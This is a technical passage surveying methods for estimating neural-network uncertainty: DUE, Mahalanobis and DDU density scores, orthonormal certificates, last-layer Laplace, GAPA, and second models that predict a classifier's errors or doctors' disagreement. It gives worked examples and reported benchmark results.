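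The scale $s$ affects calibration more than ranking, since multiplying every variance by the same number doesn't change their order. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $s$ on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that one can draw random logits from the normal distribution instead of using the formula. This repeats only the last step rather than the whole forward pass, and the two approaches performed similarly in the SNGP experiments.

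### DUE: a small set of reference points

With enough training examples, the variance from random Fourier features shrinks everywhere, even where there are no data. This happens because the cosine functions extend over the whole feature space, so every example adds information about the same limited set of weights. DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) avoids this weakness. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a one-dimensional regression task with a gap in the middle of the training data. SNGP's uncertainty band was wide in the gap after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as narrow there as among the data.

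DUE instead uses inducing points, a small number of artificial reference points in feature space that stand in for the full training set. The algorithm first places them at the centres of clusters of training features, then adjusts them along with the network. Replacing $N$ examples with $m$ points reduces the main computation from order $N^3$ to order $m^2N$. The similarity function stays the same, so uncertainty still rises far from the reference points. In the regression test, DUE's uncertainty band in the gap was about equally wide for both dataset sizes. Ten inducing points were enough on CIFAR-10.

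Earlier models had also combined a neural network with a Gaussian process, an approach called deep kernel learning, but their uncertainty estimates were often poor. This is partly because their training objective includes the logarithm of the determinant of the similarity matrix as a penalty. For two examples with similarity $k$, and ignoring noise, the determinant is $1-k^2$. Its logarithm is 0 when the features are far apart ($k = 0$) and −3.9 when they are close together ($k = 0.99$). Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving features together, which encourages collapse.

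Two of these earlier models, with unconstrained backbones, reached AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With residual connections and spectral normalization, both reached about 0.96. However, the unconstrained versions also used an older architecture, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the constraint. In the same paper, SNGP and DUQ both scored 0.940, and an ordinary network scored 0.932.

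For classification, DUE measures uncertainty by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which, as in SNGP, mixes noise and ignorance. For regression, the Gaussian process gives a separate variance for the underlying function. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used this variance to decide which predictions of a treatment's effect to refer to an expert, in a dataset of about 750 cases from an infant health programme. Referring a random 10% of cases left an average error of 0.91 on the rest, while referring the 10% with the highest variance reduced it to 0.48.

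### Whether distance between inputs is meaningful

These methods preserve Euclidean distance, which for images is calculated from the differences between corresponding pixels. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values without changing what it shows, while a detail that changes the correct label may affect only a few. Liu and colleagues state their theory for a distance that reflects meaningful differences, such as how much two sentences differ in meaning, but spectral normalization does not provide one. They cite work which found that residual networks approximately preserve distances in the coarse structure of images. This only partly addresses the problem, because fine details can matter too.

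Postels and colleagues tested whether stronger regularization gives better uncertainty estimates. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with different regularization strengths, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and scored how well each network's uncertainty estimates ranked its errors. For DUQ, the rank correlation between regularization strength and this score was −0.83, so stronger regularization went with worse estimates. SNGP and DDU showed no clear benefit from it either.

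Only one of the four methods tested improved clearly as its regularization grew stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.96. It trains the network to reconstruct the input from its features, which preserves information without constraining distances. The researchers suspect that Euclidean distance is the problem for the other three. Their experiment does not prove this, but it shows that engineers cannot expect better estimates just from tightening the constraint.

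Distance preservation has more support on tabular data, where each column is a measured quantity. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) paired the inputs of 13 real datasets with artificial answers generated from known random functions, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty for every input. They added spectral normalization to eight neural-network methods and compared it with strong weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, to check that the effect was not just due to stronger regularization.

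Spectral normalization preserved local distances better in every case. It raised the correlation with the correct value by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. Weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization made no difference for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions. In the main benchmark, a variant of SNGP with separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates was one of the two best of 17 methods.

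A test with wine shows the limits of distance even on such data. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as unfamiliar inputs. Most red wines are far from the white ones, and the SNGP variant detected the red wines with an AUROC of 0.976. Among red and white wines at the same distance from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.547, close to guessing. On these wines, an ensemble reached 0.666, and a classifier trained on labelled red and white wines reached 0.954. The red wines therefore still differed from the white ones in their combinations of measurements, but the distance-based estimate hardly reflected this difference.

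### Distance and evidence in attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have residual connections, and Liu and colleagues already applied SNGP to the language model BERT. More recent work brings distance into the attention layer, which computes each output as a weighted average over other inputs. One example is *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025). A neural process receives a set of solved examples and predicts the answers for new inputs. As *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) describes the method, it maps the inputs into a space that approximately satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition and gives nearby examples more weight:

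$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(-\|u_i-u_j\|/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big(-\|u_i-u_{j'}\|/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the positions of the new input and of a solved example, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The weights always sum to one, so they show which examples are closer than others but not how close any of them is. Two examples at distances 1 and 2 receive the same weights as two at distances 101 and 102.

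Chatzis and Papadoulas (2026), in *Lévy Attention*, keep the total that this division removes. Their attention layer predicts missing or future values in irregular time series, such as a patient's vital signs. For each query, the layer adds up its similarity to all the observations and reports the sum as evidence. It also reports disagreement, the weighted spread of the observed values that it averages. Both come from the same forward pass as the prediction and combine into one score:

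$$\hat\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{disagreement}}{\text{evidence}}}$$

A disagreement of 4 gives a score of 0.2 when the evidence is 100 and 0.4 when it is 25. In the experiments, disagreement was more useful than evidence for ranking predictions. It did better than Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes in every run on two datasets. Evidence was highly informative where observations were sparse but uninformative where they were dense. Replacing the attention layer increased the prediction error by at most 5.6% compared with a matched model.

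Lévy Attention does not constrain the earlier layers, so feature collapse there can still give an unfamiliar time series plenty of evidence.

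## Distance and density measures added to a trained network

DUQ, SNGP and DUE build distance into the final layer, so they also change the predictions. An engineer can instead keep the final layer and add a separate component that measures distance. The training examples pass through the trained network once, and the component stores a summary of their features. It then scores each new input by how well the input's features match that summary. The summary can be class means, a density, directions in which the features hardly vary, or a sample of the network's internal values.

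### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, describe each class by a normal distribution in feature space. From the features $f(x_i)$ of the $N$ training examples, they calculate a mean for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

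The covariance matrix describes how widely features spread around their class mean in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to this spread, and the score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$u(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose there are only two features, with a mean of (0, 0) for "cat" and (8, 0) for "dog". Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The last column of the table gives the softmax probability implied by these distributions when both classes are equally common.

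| Features | Ordinary distance to "cat" | Squared Mahalanobis distance to "cat" | Squared Mahalanobis distance to "dog" | Score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 99.97% |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 88% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 99.97% |

The third input is nearer to "cat" than the second in ordinary distance, but it lies four standard deviations away in a direction where cats and dogs hardly vary. The softmax gives it the same probability as a perfectly typical cat. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the class density:

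$$\ln p(f \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2} f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but it remains in the Mahalanobis score. The other terms are linear in the features, as in an ordinary final layer.

Lee and colleagues use this equivalence to suggest that the features of a trained classifier may be normally distributed, though it does not prove this, because other distributions can lead to the same linear layer. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

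Two additions raised the detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.94 to 0.99. One alters the input slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that lowers the Mahalanobis score. The other takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, using weights from a small classifier that learns to tell normal from abnormal examples. Lee and colleagues report that the settings can also be tuned without real out-of-distribution data. An engineer can add a class without retraining the network by calculating the class's mean and updating the stored covariance.

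### DDU: density for ignorance, entropy for noise

The Mahalanobis score takes the features as they are. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, suggest that it needed its additions for this reason. Their method, DDU, is the clearest example of a hybrid. It trains a residual network with spectral normalization, to make feature collapse less likely, and otherwise uses the standard cross-entropy loss and softmax. After training, one pass through the training data provides a mean $\mu_c$ and a separate covariance $\Sigma_c$ for each class. Together they form a Gaussian mixture, which gives the density of the training data at any point $z$ in feature space:

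$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and softmax entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Neither step needs unfamiliar examples.

| Density | Softmax entropy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Familiar and clear |
| High | High | Familiar but ambiguous |
| Low | Any value | Unfamiliar, so the entropy is not meaningful |

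Entropy is useful only where density is high, partly because aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the labels that occur for a given input. An input that never occurs has no label distribution, and the formula $p(y \mid x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$ becomes zero divided by zero.

In practice, the softmax entropy of a single network is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five softmax networks on the same one-dimensional data, and in the region without training data, the entropy was high or low depending on the network. In the earlier toy case, two networks predict 90/10 and 10/90 for an unfamiliar input. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than the 1 bit of a 50/50 prediction for a noisy input, so an engineer with only one of the networks would consider the unfamiliar input more certain. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if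 two inputs have about the same total entropy and an ensemble assigns clearly more mutual information to one of them, at least one member gives that input the lower softmax entropy.

The Gaussian mixture could also supply class probabilities, making the softmax unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the model that best fits the distribution of the features is generally not the one that best predicts their labels. On artificial data with three classes and 4% wrong labels, a mixture fitted this way assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to an ambiguous example.

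Dirty-MNIST, a dataset created to test the two estimates separately, adds digits with several plausible labels to the usual handwritten ones. Pictures of clothing served as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing were arbitrary. In a spectrally normalized residual network, density separated clothing from digits and, as intended, did not distinguish clear from ambiguous digits. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures without residual connections, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

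Unlike standard evidential networks, DDU also behaved correctly as training data increased. With more of Dirty-MNIST in the training set, density rose while entropy stayed about the same.

The separation matters most in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues had the algorithm choose digits to label, five at a time, from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network that chose by softmax entropy never got above about 50% accuracy because it kept choosing ambiguous digits. DDU reached 70% with 240 labels. It also did better than SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16, and about as well as the mutual information of a three-network ensemble.

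### Orthonormal certificates

A component can also detect unfamiliar inputs without modelling the classes. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) starts from a thought experiment in which a classifier learns to output 0 for the training data and 1 for some other dataset. The classifier's form depends on the other dataset, but every such classifier outputs 0 for the training data. When the unfamiliar data are unknown, one can therefore train many different functions to output 0 for the training data and check whether any of them gives an output far from 0 for a new input.

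These functions, called certificates, can be linear. Each is a weight vector that multiplies the features $\phi(x)$, and the columns of a matrix $C$ hold all of them. With squared error, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|C^\top\phi(x_i)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|C^\top C - I\big\|$$

and the uncertainty of a new input is $\|C^\top\phi(x)\|^2$. The first term pushes the responses to the training features towards zero. The second keeps the certificates at length one and at right angles to each other. Without it, training could set all weights to zero, and the certificates would never respond to anything.

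The best linear certificates are the directions in which the training features stay closest to zero. In the example with cats and dogs, a single certificate would use the second feature, whose average square is 0.25, compared with 36 for the first. The input (0, 2) gets a score of 4, which is 16 times the training average. But (40, 0) gets a score of zero, even though it lies far beyond both classes and its squared Mahalanobis distance to "dog" is 256. Certificates therefore detect unfamiliar inputs only if these differ enough from the training data in the directions where the training data hardly vary. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz reach the same conclusion for normally distributed data.

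The number of certificates also matters, because if there are as many certificates as features and they are exactly orthonormal, the score is just the squared length of the feature vector. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz suggest setting the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the scores on familiar data. The 99th percentile, for example, flags about one familiar input in a hundred.

Fitted to a finished network in this way, certificates are an external method, although Gawlikowski and colleagues class them as internal.

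Because certificates do not measure noise, the same paper pairs them, for regression, with an extra output layer that predicts quantiles and can also be added to a trained network. Training this layer minimizes the pinball loss, which multiplies the error by the quantile level $\tau$ if the true answer lies above the prediction and by $1-\tau$ if it lies below. At $\tau = 0.9$, an answer one unit above the prediction adds 0.9 to the loss, and an answer one unit below adds 0.1. The loss is therefore lowest when 90% of answers lie below the prediction. Since $\tau$ is an input to the layer, one model provides every quantile, and the distance between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty. In a test on eight tabular datasets, only this method and an ordinary variance head produced reasonably calibrated 95% intervals on all of them. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz do not add the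 certificate and quantile estimates, because the two have different units. The same applies to density and entropy in DDU.

### Last-layer Laplace

Last-layer Laplace applies SNGP's Laplace approximation to the final layer of a trained network. It uses the network's ordinary features $\phi(x)$ instead of random Fourier features and needs no retraining. As in SNGP, the variance of a logit is $\phi(x)^\top\hat\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layer's weights.

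Gillis and Trappenberg cite a finding that even this small addition reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks. The effect follows from how the two quantities grow. If the features become $s$ times as long, a logit $a$ grows to $sa$ and its variance $v$ to $s^2v$ (leaving out the constant term of the layer). The shrunken logit then approaches a limit:

$$\frac{s\,a}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}s^2v}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{a}{\sqrt{\pi v/8}}$$

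With a logit of 3 and a variance of 1, the probability levels off at 99.2%, whereas the original network's probability approaches 100%.

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the method has two limitations. Its single normal distribution covers only solutions close to the trained weights, and it treats the features as certain, as SNGP does. The formula also gives almost no variance to an input whose features are close to zero, even if no training example has such features.

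### GAPA: uncertainty inside the network

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) models uncertainty in the activations instead of the weights. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, the pre-activations $z$, and then applies a fixed function $\phi$, such as a ReLU, to each. The paper's method, GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations), replaces $\phi$ with a Gaussian process whose mean is $\phi$. The variance of this process is small for pre-activations like those of the training data and grows with distance from them.

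The preparation needs training inputs but no labels. GAPA runs the inputs through the finished network once and stores the pre-activations at one or more layers. A clustering algorithm then reduces them to a smaller set of reference points. For a new input with pre-activations $z_*$, GAPA looks up the nearest reference points, 50 by default, and calculates a variance for each neuron $i$:

$$\sigma_i^2(z_*) = k_i(z_*,z_*) - \mathbf{k}_i^\top\big(K_i+\sigma_n^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_i, \qquad k_i(z,z') = c_i^2\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

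The vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ contains the similarities between $z_*$ and the reference points, and the matrix $K_i$ contains those among the reference points. The small constant $\sigma_n^2$ keeps the calculation stable. GAPA takes the scale $c_i$ from the spread of the neuron's stored pre-activations and the length $\ell$ from typical distances in the training data, so neither requires training. The variance rises with distance up to a maximum of $c_i^2$, and $\ell$ determines how quickly it rises.

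Using only the 50 nearest reference points saves computation and cannot understate the variance relative to using all the reference points, because additional observations never increase the variance of a Gaussian process. This guarantee does not cover a comparison with all the stored pre-activations.

The activations keep their original values because of the way a Gaussian process learns. It starts from a prior mean and corrects it wherever the observed values differ. GAPA uses $\phi$ as the prior mean and the values of $\phi$ at the reference points $Z$ as the observations:

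$$\mu(z_*) = \phi(z_*) + A(z_*)\,\big[\phi(Z)-\phi(Z)\big] = \phi(z_*)$$

The bracket is zero, so the weights $A(z_*)$ produce no correction. The variance still falls near the reference points because its formula depends on the observations' locations, not their values. Since $\phi$ is known everywhere, this variance is best understood as a measure of distance from the training data in a form that later layers can process.

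Those layers carry the variance forward alongside the usual values. A linear layer with weights $W_{ij}$ and a nonlinear function $g$ change it as follows:

$$v_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_j W_{ij}^2\, v_j, \qquad v^{\text{out}} \approx g'(\mu)^2\, v$$

Two inputs with variances of 0.5 and 1 and weights of 2 and −1 give an output variance of 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3. A ReLU keeps the variance if its input is positive and sets it to zero if the input is negative. If several layers use GAPA, each adds its own variance to the variance from the previous layer. The means go through the ordinary forward pass, so the final logits, or the predicted value in regression, are identical to the original network's.

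This exactness depends on a simplification. If the input to a ReLU varied around 0 with a variance of 1, the ReLU's average output would be about 0.4, but GAPA carries forward a mean of 0. The variance rule also treats neurons as independent. If two activations always rise and fall together by the same amount, their difference does not vary, but the rule still adds their variances.

In classification, GAPA changes the probabilities without changing the original logits. It divides each logit by $\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v_c}$ before the softmax, as SNGP does, but with a separate variance $v_c$ for each class. This can reverse the order of the classes. For example, logits of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 10 and 0 become 1.35 and 2.5. The predicted class is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the system takes it from the original logits.

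Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA with other methods on small image classifiers. The next table gives AUROCs, averaged over five random seeds, for detecting unfamiliar images by the entropy of the final probabilities. VaLLA is a more elaborate Laplace method, used here with 200 reference points.

| Familiar data and network | Unfamiliar data | Original network | Last-layer Laplace | VaLLA | GAPA |
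|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two-layer network | Clothing | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.919 | 0.963 |
| Clothing, two-layer network | Handwritten digits | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | SVHN | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | SVHN | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.953 |

GAPA improved on the original network in every row. It roughly matched VaLLA on the residual networks and took about a hundredth as long at test time. VaLLA was clearly better on a smaller ResNet-20, at 0.940 against 0.907. Expected calibration error on familiar digits rose slightly, from 0.005 to 0.016.

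The choice of layer involves a trade-off. In a four-layer network trained on digits, adding GAPA to the last layer instead of the third raised the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.951. But it also made the predicted probabilities for familiar digits worse, raising the average negative log-likelihood from 0.068 to 0.117.

Bergna and colleagues tested GAPA for regression on three large datasets, including flight delays and taxi trips, and it had the best negative log-likelihood on all three. The regression version also trains a small network on labelled data to predict the noise variance, so the result does not show how much the Gaussian process contributed. On the taxi data, GAPA did worse than the original network (4.04 against 3.76) on a second score, which extends the average absolute error to whole distributions.

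Bergna and colleagues also added GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They stored about 12 million pre-activations from Wikipedia text and tested whether the epistemic estimate could distinguish other Wikipedia passages from general web text. With more than about a thousand reference points, it did better than rescaling the logits by a single number, even though they chose the best number using the test data. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the language model had probably seen similar web text in training. The test therefore shows that GAPA can detect text unlike the stored sample, but doesn't establish that it can detect gaps in the model's knowledge.

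### Compact features and scores from several layers

These methods depend on the network's features, so Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested whether the methods work better when each class forms a tighter cluster. The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and took features from an early layer, which mostly captures texture, and the last layer, which captures the type of object. Ray combined these features, scaled them to length one and calculated a Mahalanobis score. A small network, trained on familiar images, SVHN house numbers, and noise images, then merged this score with the softmax entropy and the similarity to the nearest class mean. Some versions also used CenterLoss, a training penalty that makes each class's features more compact.

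| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| With CenterLoss, last layer only | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| With CenterLoss, merging network trained without SVHN | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

Ray concludes that CenterLoss harms detection and suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix. The evidence for this is weak because each row comes from a single training run. When Ray trained the version with CenterLoss five times, its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The 0.012 gain from removing CenterLoss could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

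The benefit of using two layers is about as small, but it has independent support from Lee and colleagues, who had already found that features from earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than those from the last layers. The last row of the table shows that detection was slightly better without real unfamiliar images such as SVHN, even when tested on SVHN. This contradicts Ray's argument that the merging network needs such images.

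Ray's best version also outperformed an ensemble, which averaged 0.883. But the merging network was trained on SVHN and noise images, and the test included other images of both kinds. The ensemble had no such training. The fairest comparison is on the CIFAR-100 classes, which the merging network was not trained on. There, the best version scored 0.908 and the ensemble 0.878.

### Collapsed features and wrong answers

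Every score in this section depends on the backbone giving different inputs different features. If a bird and a cat have the same features, they also get the same Mahalanobis distance, density and response from every certificate. A better density model cannot correct this. Unlike DDU, methods for finished networks cannot change how the features are learned, although residual connections already help keep inputs distinct, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. GAPA and multi-layer Mahalanobis scores can use earlier layers, but this helps only if the bird and the cat still differ there.

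Even with good features, density does not indicate whether the network's answer is right. Swapping the outputs of an accurate cat-or-dog classifier makes nearly all its answers wrong but leaves the density of every input unchanged. More realistically, ambiguous digits have high density, yet the network often misclassifies them. A classifier can also correctly label a low-density input, such as a truck of a type it has never seen.

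Postels and colleagues likewise argue that success at detecting unfamiliar inputs does not show that an uncertainty score is related to the classifier's errors, because a detector can recognise such inputs without taking the classifier into account. They therefore also test whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls on gradually altered images. A method can do well on this test only if its uncertainty reflects how the classifier performs.

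## A second model that predicts the first model's errors

A second model can learn from the network's mistakes to predict whether the network's answer is right, which the density of the training data around the input does not show. It takes the input, or the features that the network computes for it, and predicts the likely size of the error. The main network can stay as it is, so an engineer can add the second model after training.

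### Predicting the loss

The simplest version is a small head $u$ that reads the features $e(x)$ and predicts the main network's loss on each example. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, give its training objective as

$$\big(u(e(x)) - L(y, f(x))\big)^2$$

where $L(y, f(x))$ is the loss of the main network's prediction. A squared error is lowest at the average, so the head learns the average loss of examples with similar features. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90% for a group of similar photographs, but only 80% of them show cats and the rest show dogs. The average cross-entropy is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.545 nats, whereas the entropy of the classifier's own output is only 0.325. The head's estimate is higher because it reflects the classifier's overconfidence. The target can also be correctness, with 0 for a right answer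 and 1 for a wrong one. In this example, the head would then learn an error rate of 20%.

If the head and the backbone train together, the head's gradients change the features and can make the classifier worse. Kirchhof and colleagues observed this conflict, so they stopped the head's gradients from reaching the backbone. Freezing the backbone also let them compute and store the features once, which cut the head's training time for a large image network from 18 days to about two and a half hours. Their final version replaces the squared error with a ranking loss, which requires only that the image with the higher loss in each pair gets the higher score. The resulting score has no fixed scale, so it can rank images but cannot be read as an expected loss.

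*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) uses a different target. Its second network, ConfidNet, predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If a classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 8% for a picture of a dog, its ordinary confidence is 0.9 but the target is 0.08. A target above $1/2$ means the answer is right, and a target below $1/K$, with $K$ classes, means it is wrong. Between these values, either is possible. The true class is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet must estimate the target from the features. It ranked errors better than softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout on every dataset tested, with the clearest gains for small models and datasets.

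### Why the errors should come from held-out data

ConfidNet is trained on the same images as the classifier, and a network makes far fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of 50,000 training images leaves only 50 mistakes to learn from. If it is right on 94% of new images, its error rate on them is 60 times its error rate on the training images. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that methods of this kind may fail for this reason when training accuracy is high. Kirchhof and colleagues also train the second model on the classifier's training images, but this matters less if the classifier still makes many mistakes on them, as is likely with many thousands of classes.

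The second model should learn from the main network's errors on examples that were not used to train the main network. If there are too few examples to set some aside, cross-validation can supply the errors. The engineer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a network on four and records its errors on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been left out once. These networks are trained on less data than the final one, so their errors tend to be slightly larger than the final network's errors on new examples. The procedure also requires several training runs, but only one main network and one second model run at test time.

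### When a second model can beat the network's own estimate

A classifier already has an estimate of its own loss. If it gives the positive class a probability $p$ and that probability is right, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, asked when a second model can do better. The actual loss differs from the classifier's estimate by

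$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (1-2p)(y-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A second model that predicts this difference therefore also predicts the error $y-p$, which the classifier could have used to improve its answer.

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 80% to everyone in two groups of equal size, but the true share of positives is 95% in one and 65% in the other. The classifier is calibrated overall but not within either group.

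| Group | Share of positives | Classifier's estimate of its squared error | Actual average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| B | 65% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A second model that can distinguish the groups predicts the last column correctly, but the same information would let the classifier change its predictions to 95% and 65%. Gollakota and colleagues prove that, in general, a second model can beat the classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group that the second model helps to identify. Conversely, suitable miscalibration of this kind always makes a better loss predictor possible. The exception is $p = 0.5$, where the factor $1-2p$ is zero. The squared error is then 0.25 whatever the label, so even a badly calibrated classifier estimates its own loss perfectly.

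Their experiments used two bank datasets, one on credit defaults and one on marketing. Second models had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated classifiers, such as naive Bayes, but almost no advantage over logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were already well calibrated. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the same theory to selective prediction and shows that a classifier's ability to choose which cases to answer is limited by how well its mistakes can be predicted.

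The theorem implies that a head on the classifier's own features either adds little to the class probabilities or has found a flaw that more training or recalibration could remove. The second model can make a lasting contribution when it has information that the main network lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere but also has the patients' medical histories. Loss prediction is also useful for tasks such as outlining objects in images, where the network may not estimate its own loss.

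### Predicting disagreement between doctors

A second model can also learn how much people disagree about an input. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, wanted to find patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. Their measure of disagreement is the chance that two doctors give different grades:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

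where $p_k$ is the share of doctors who choose grade $k$. One way to estimate it is to train a classifier on the doctors' grades and apply $U$ to its predicted probabilities. Direct uncertainty prediction instead trains a network to output the disagreement itself.

The two approaches differ when the doctors saw more than the network does. A doctor may know the patient's age, symptoms and history, while the network has only an image. Write $o$ for everything the doctors saw, $x$ for the part visible to the network and $p(o)$ for the distribution of the doctors' grades. The direct approach averages the disagreement over all patients who look the same to the network, and the classifier approach averages the grades first:

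$$h_{\text{direct}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(p(o)) \mid x\big], \qquad h_{\text{classifier}}(x) = U\big(\mathbb{E}[p(o) \mid x]\big)$$

The direct estimate is unbiased because it equals the true disagreement on average over patients. The classifier estimate is too high whenever patients with different $p(o)$ look the same, by Jensen's inequality, because $U$ is concave. The excess is the variance of $p_k(o)$ among those patients, summed over the grades.

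Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 1. The labelers see the measurement $o$, but the network receives only its absolute value. At $o = 2$, each labeler chooses the second class with probability 0.982, so two labelers disagree with probability 2 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.035. At $o = -2$, they disagree just as rarely but usually choose the first class. The network receives the same input in both cases, so the best classifier predicts 50/50, which implies a disagreement probability of 0.5.

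| Absolute value | True disagreement | Direct estimate | Estimate from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.50 |

The value of 0.5 is wrong as an estimate of the labelers' disagreement, but it correctly reflects that the network cannot tell which class is right. At an absolute value of 2, the difference of 0.465 is the variance that Johnson and colleagues estimate from pairs of labels, summed over the two classes. The direct approach removes this part of the uncertainty, so a low score means that doctors would agree on a label, but the network may still be unable to predict which one.

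The main experiment used photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy. Most images had one to three grades. The best direct models predicted high variance among the grades with an AUROC of 74.8%, against 70.6% for the classifier approach. For predicting any disagreement, the AUROCs were 78.1% and 76.6%. The classifier approach scored 73.4% on this second task before Raghu and colleagues fitted a small calibrated network to the images with several grades, so part of the original gap came from the training setup rather than the bias in the theorem.

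The theorem also concerns the true disagreement, which a few grades measure poorly. With two grades per image, the calculated value of $U$ is on average half the true value. Raghu and colleagues got poor results when they trained on the raw scores, so they sorted the images into high and low disagreement instead. Their models therefore rank patients but do not estimate the chance of disagreement. In a further test with blurred CIFAR-10 images, the direct approach scored 85.3% against 79.1% even though nothing was hidden from the network, so its advantage there must have another cause.

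On a smaller set of images, three specialists had discussed each case and agreed on a grade. The direct models predicted better than the classifier approach when the majority of individual grades differed from this consensus, with AUROCs of about 80% to 81% versus 78% to 79%. The direct models ranked these cases about as well as five doctors' grades would, and the classifier approach ranked them about as well as four doctors' grades would.

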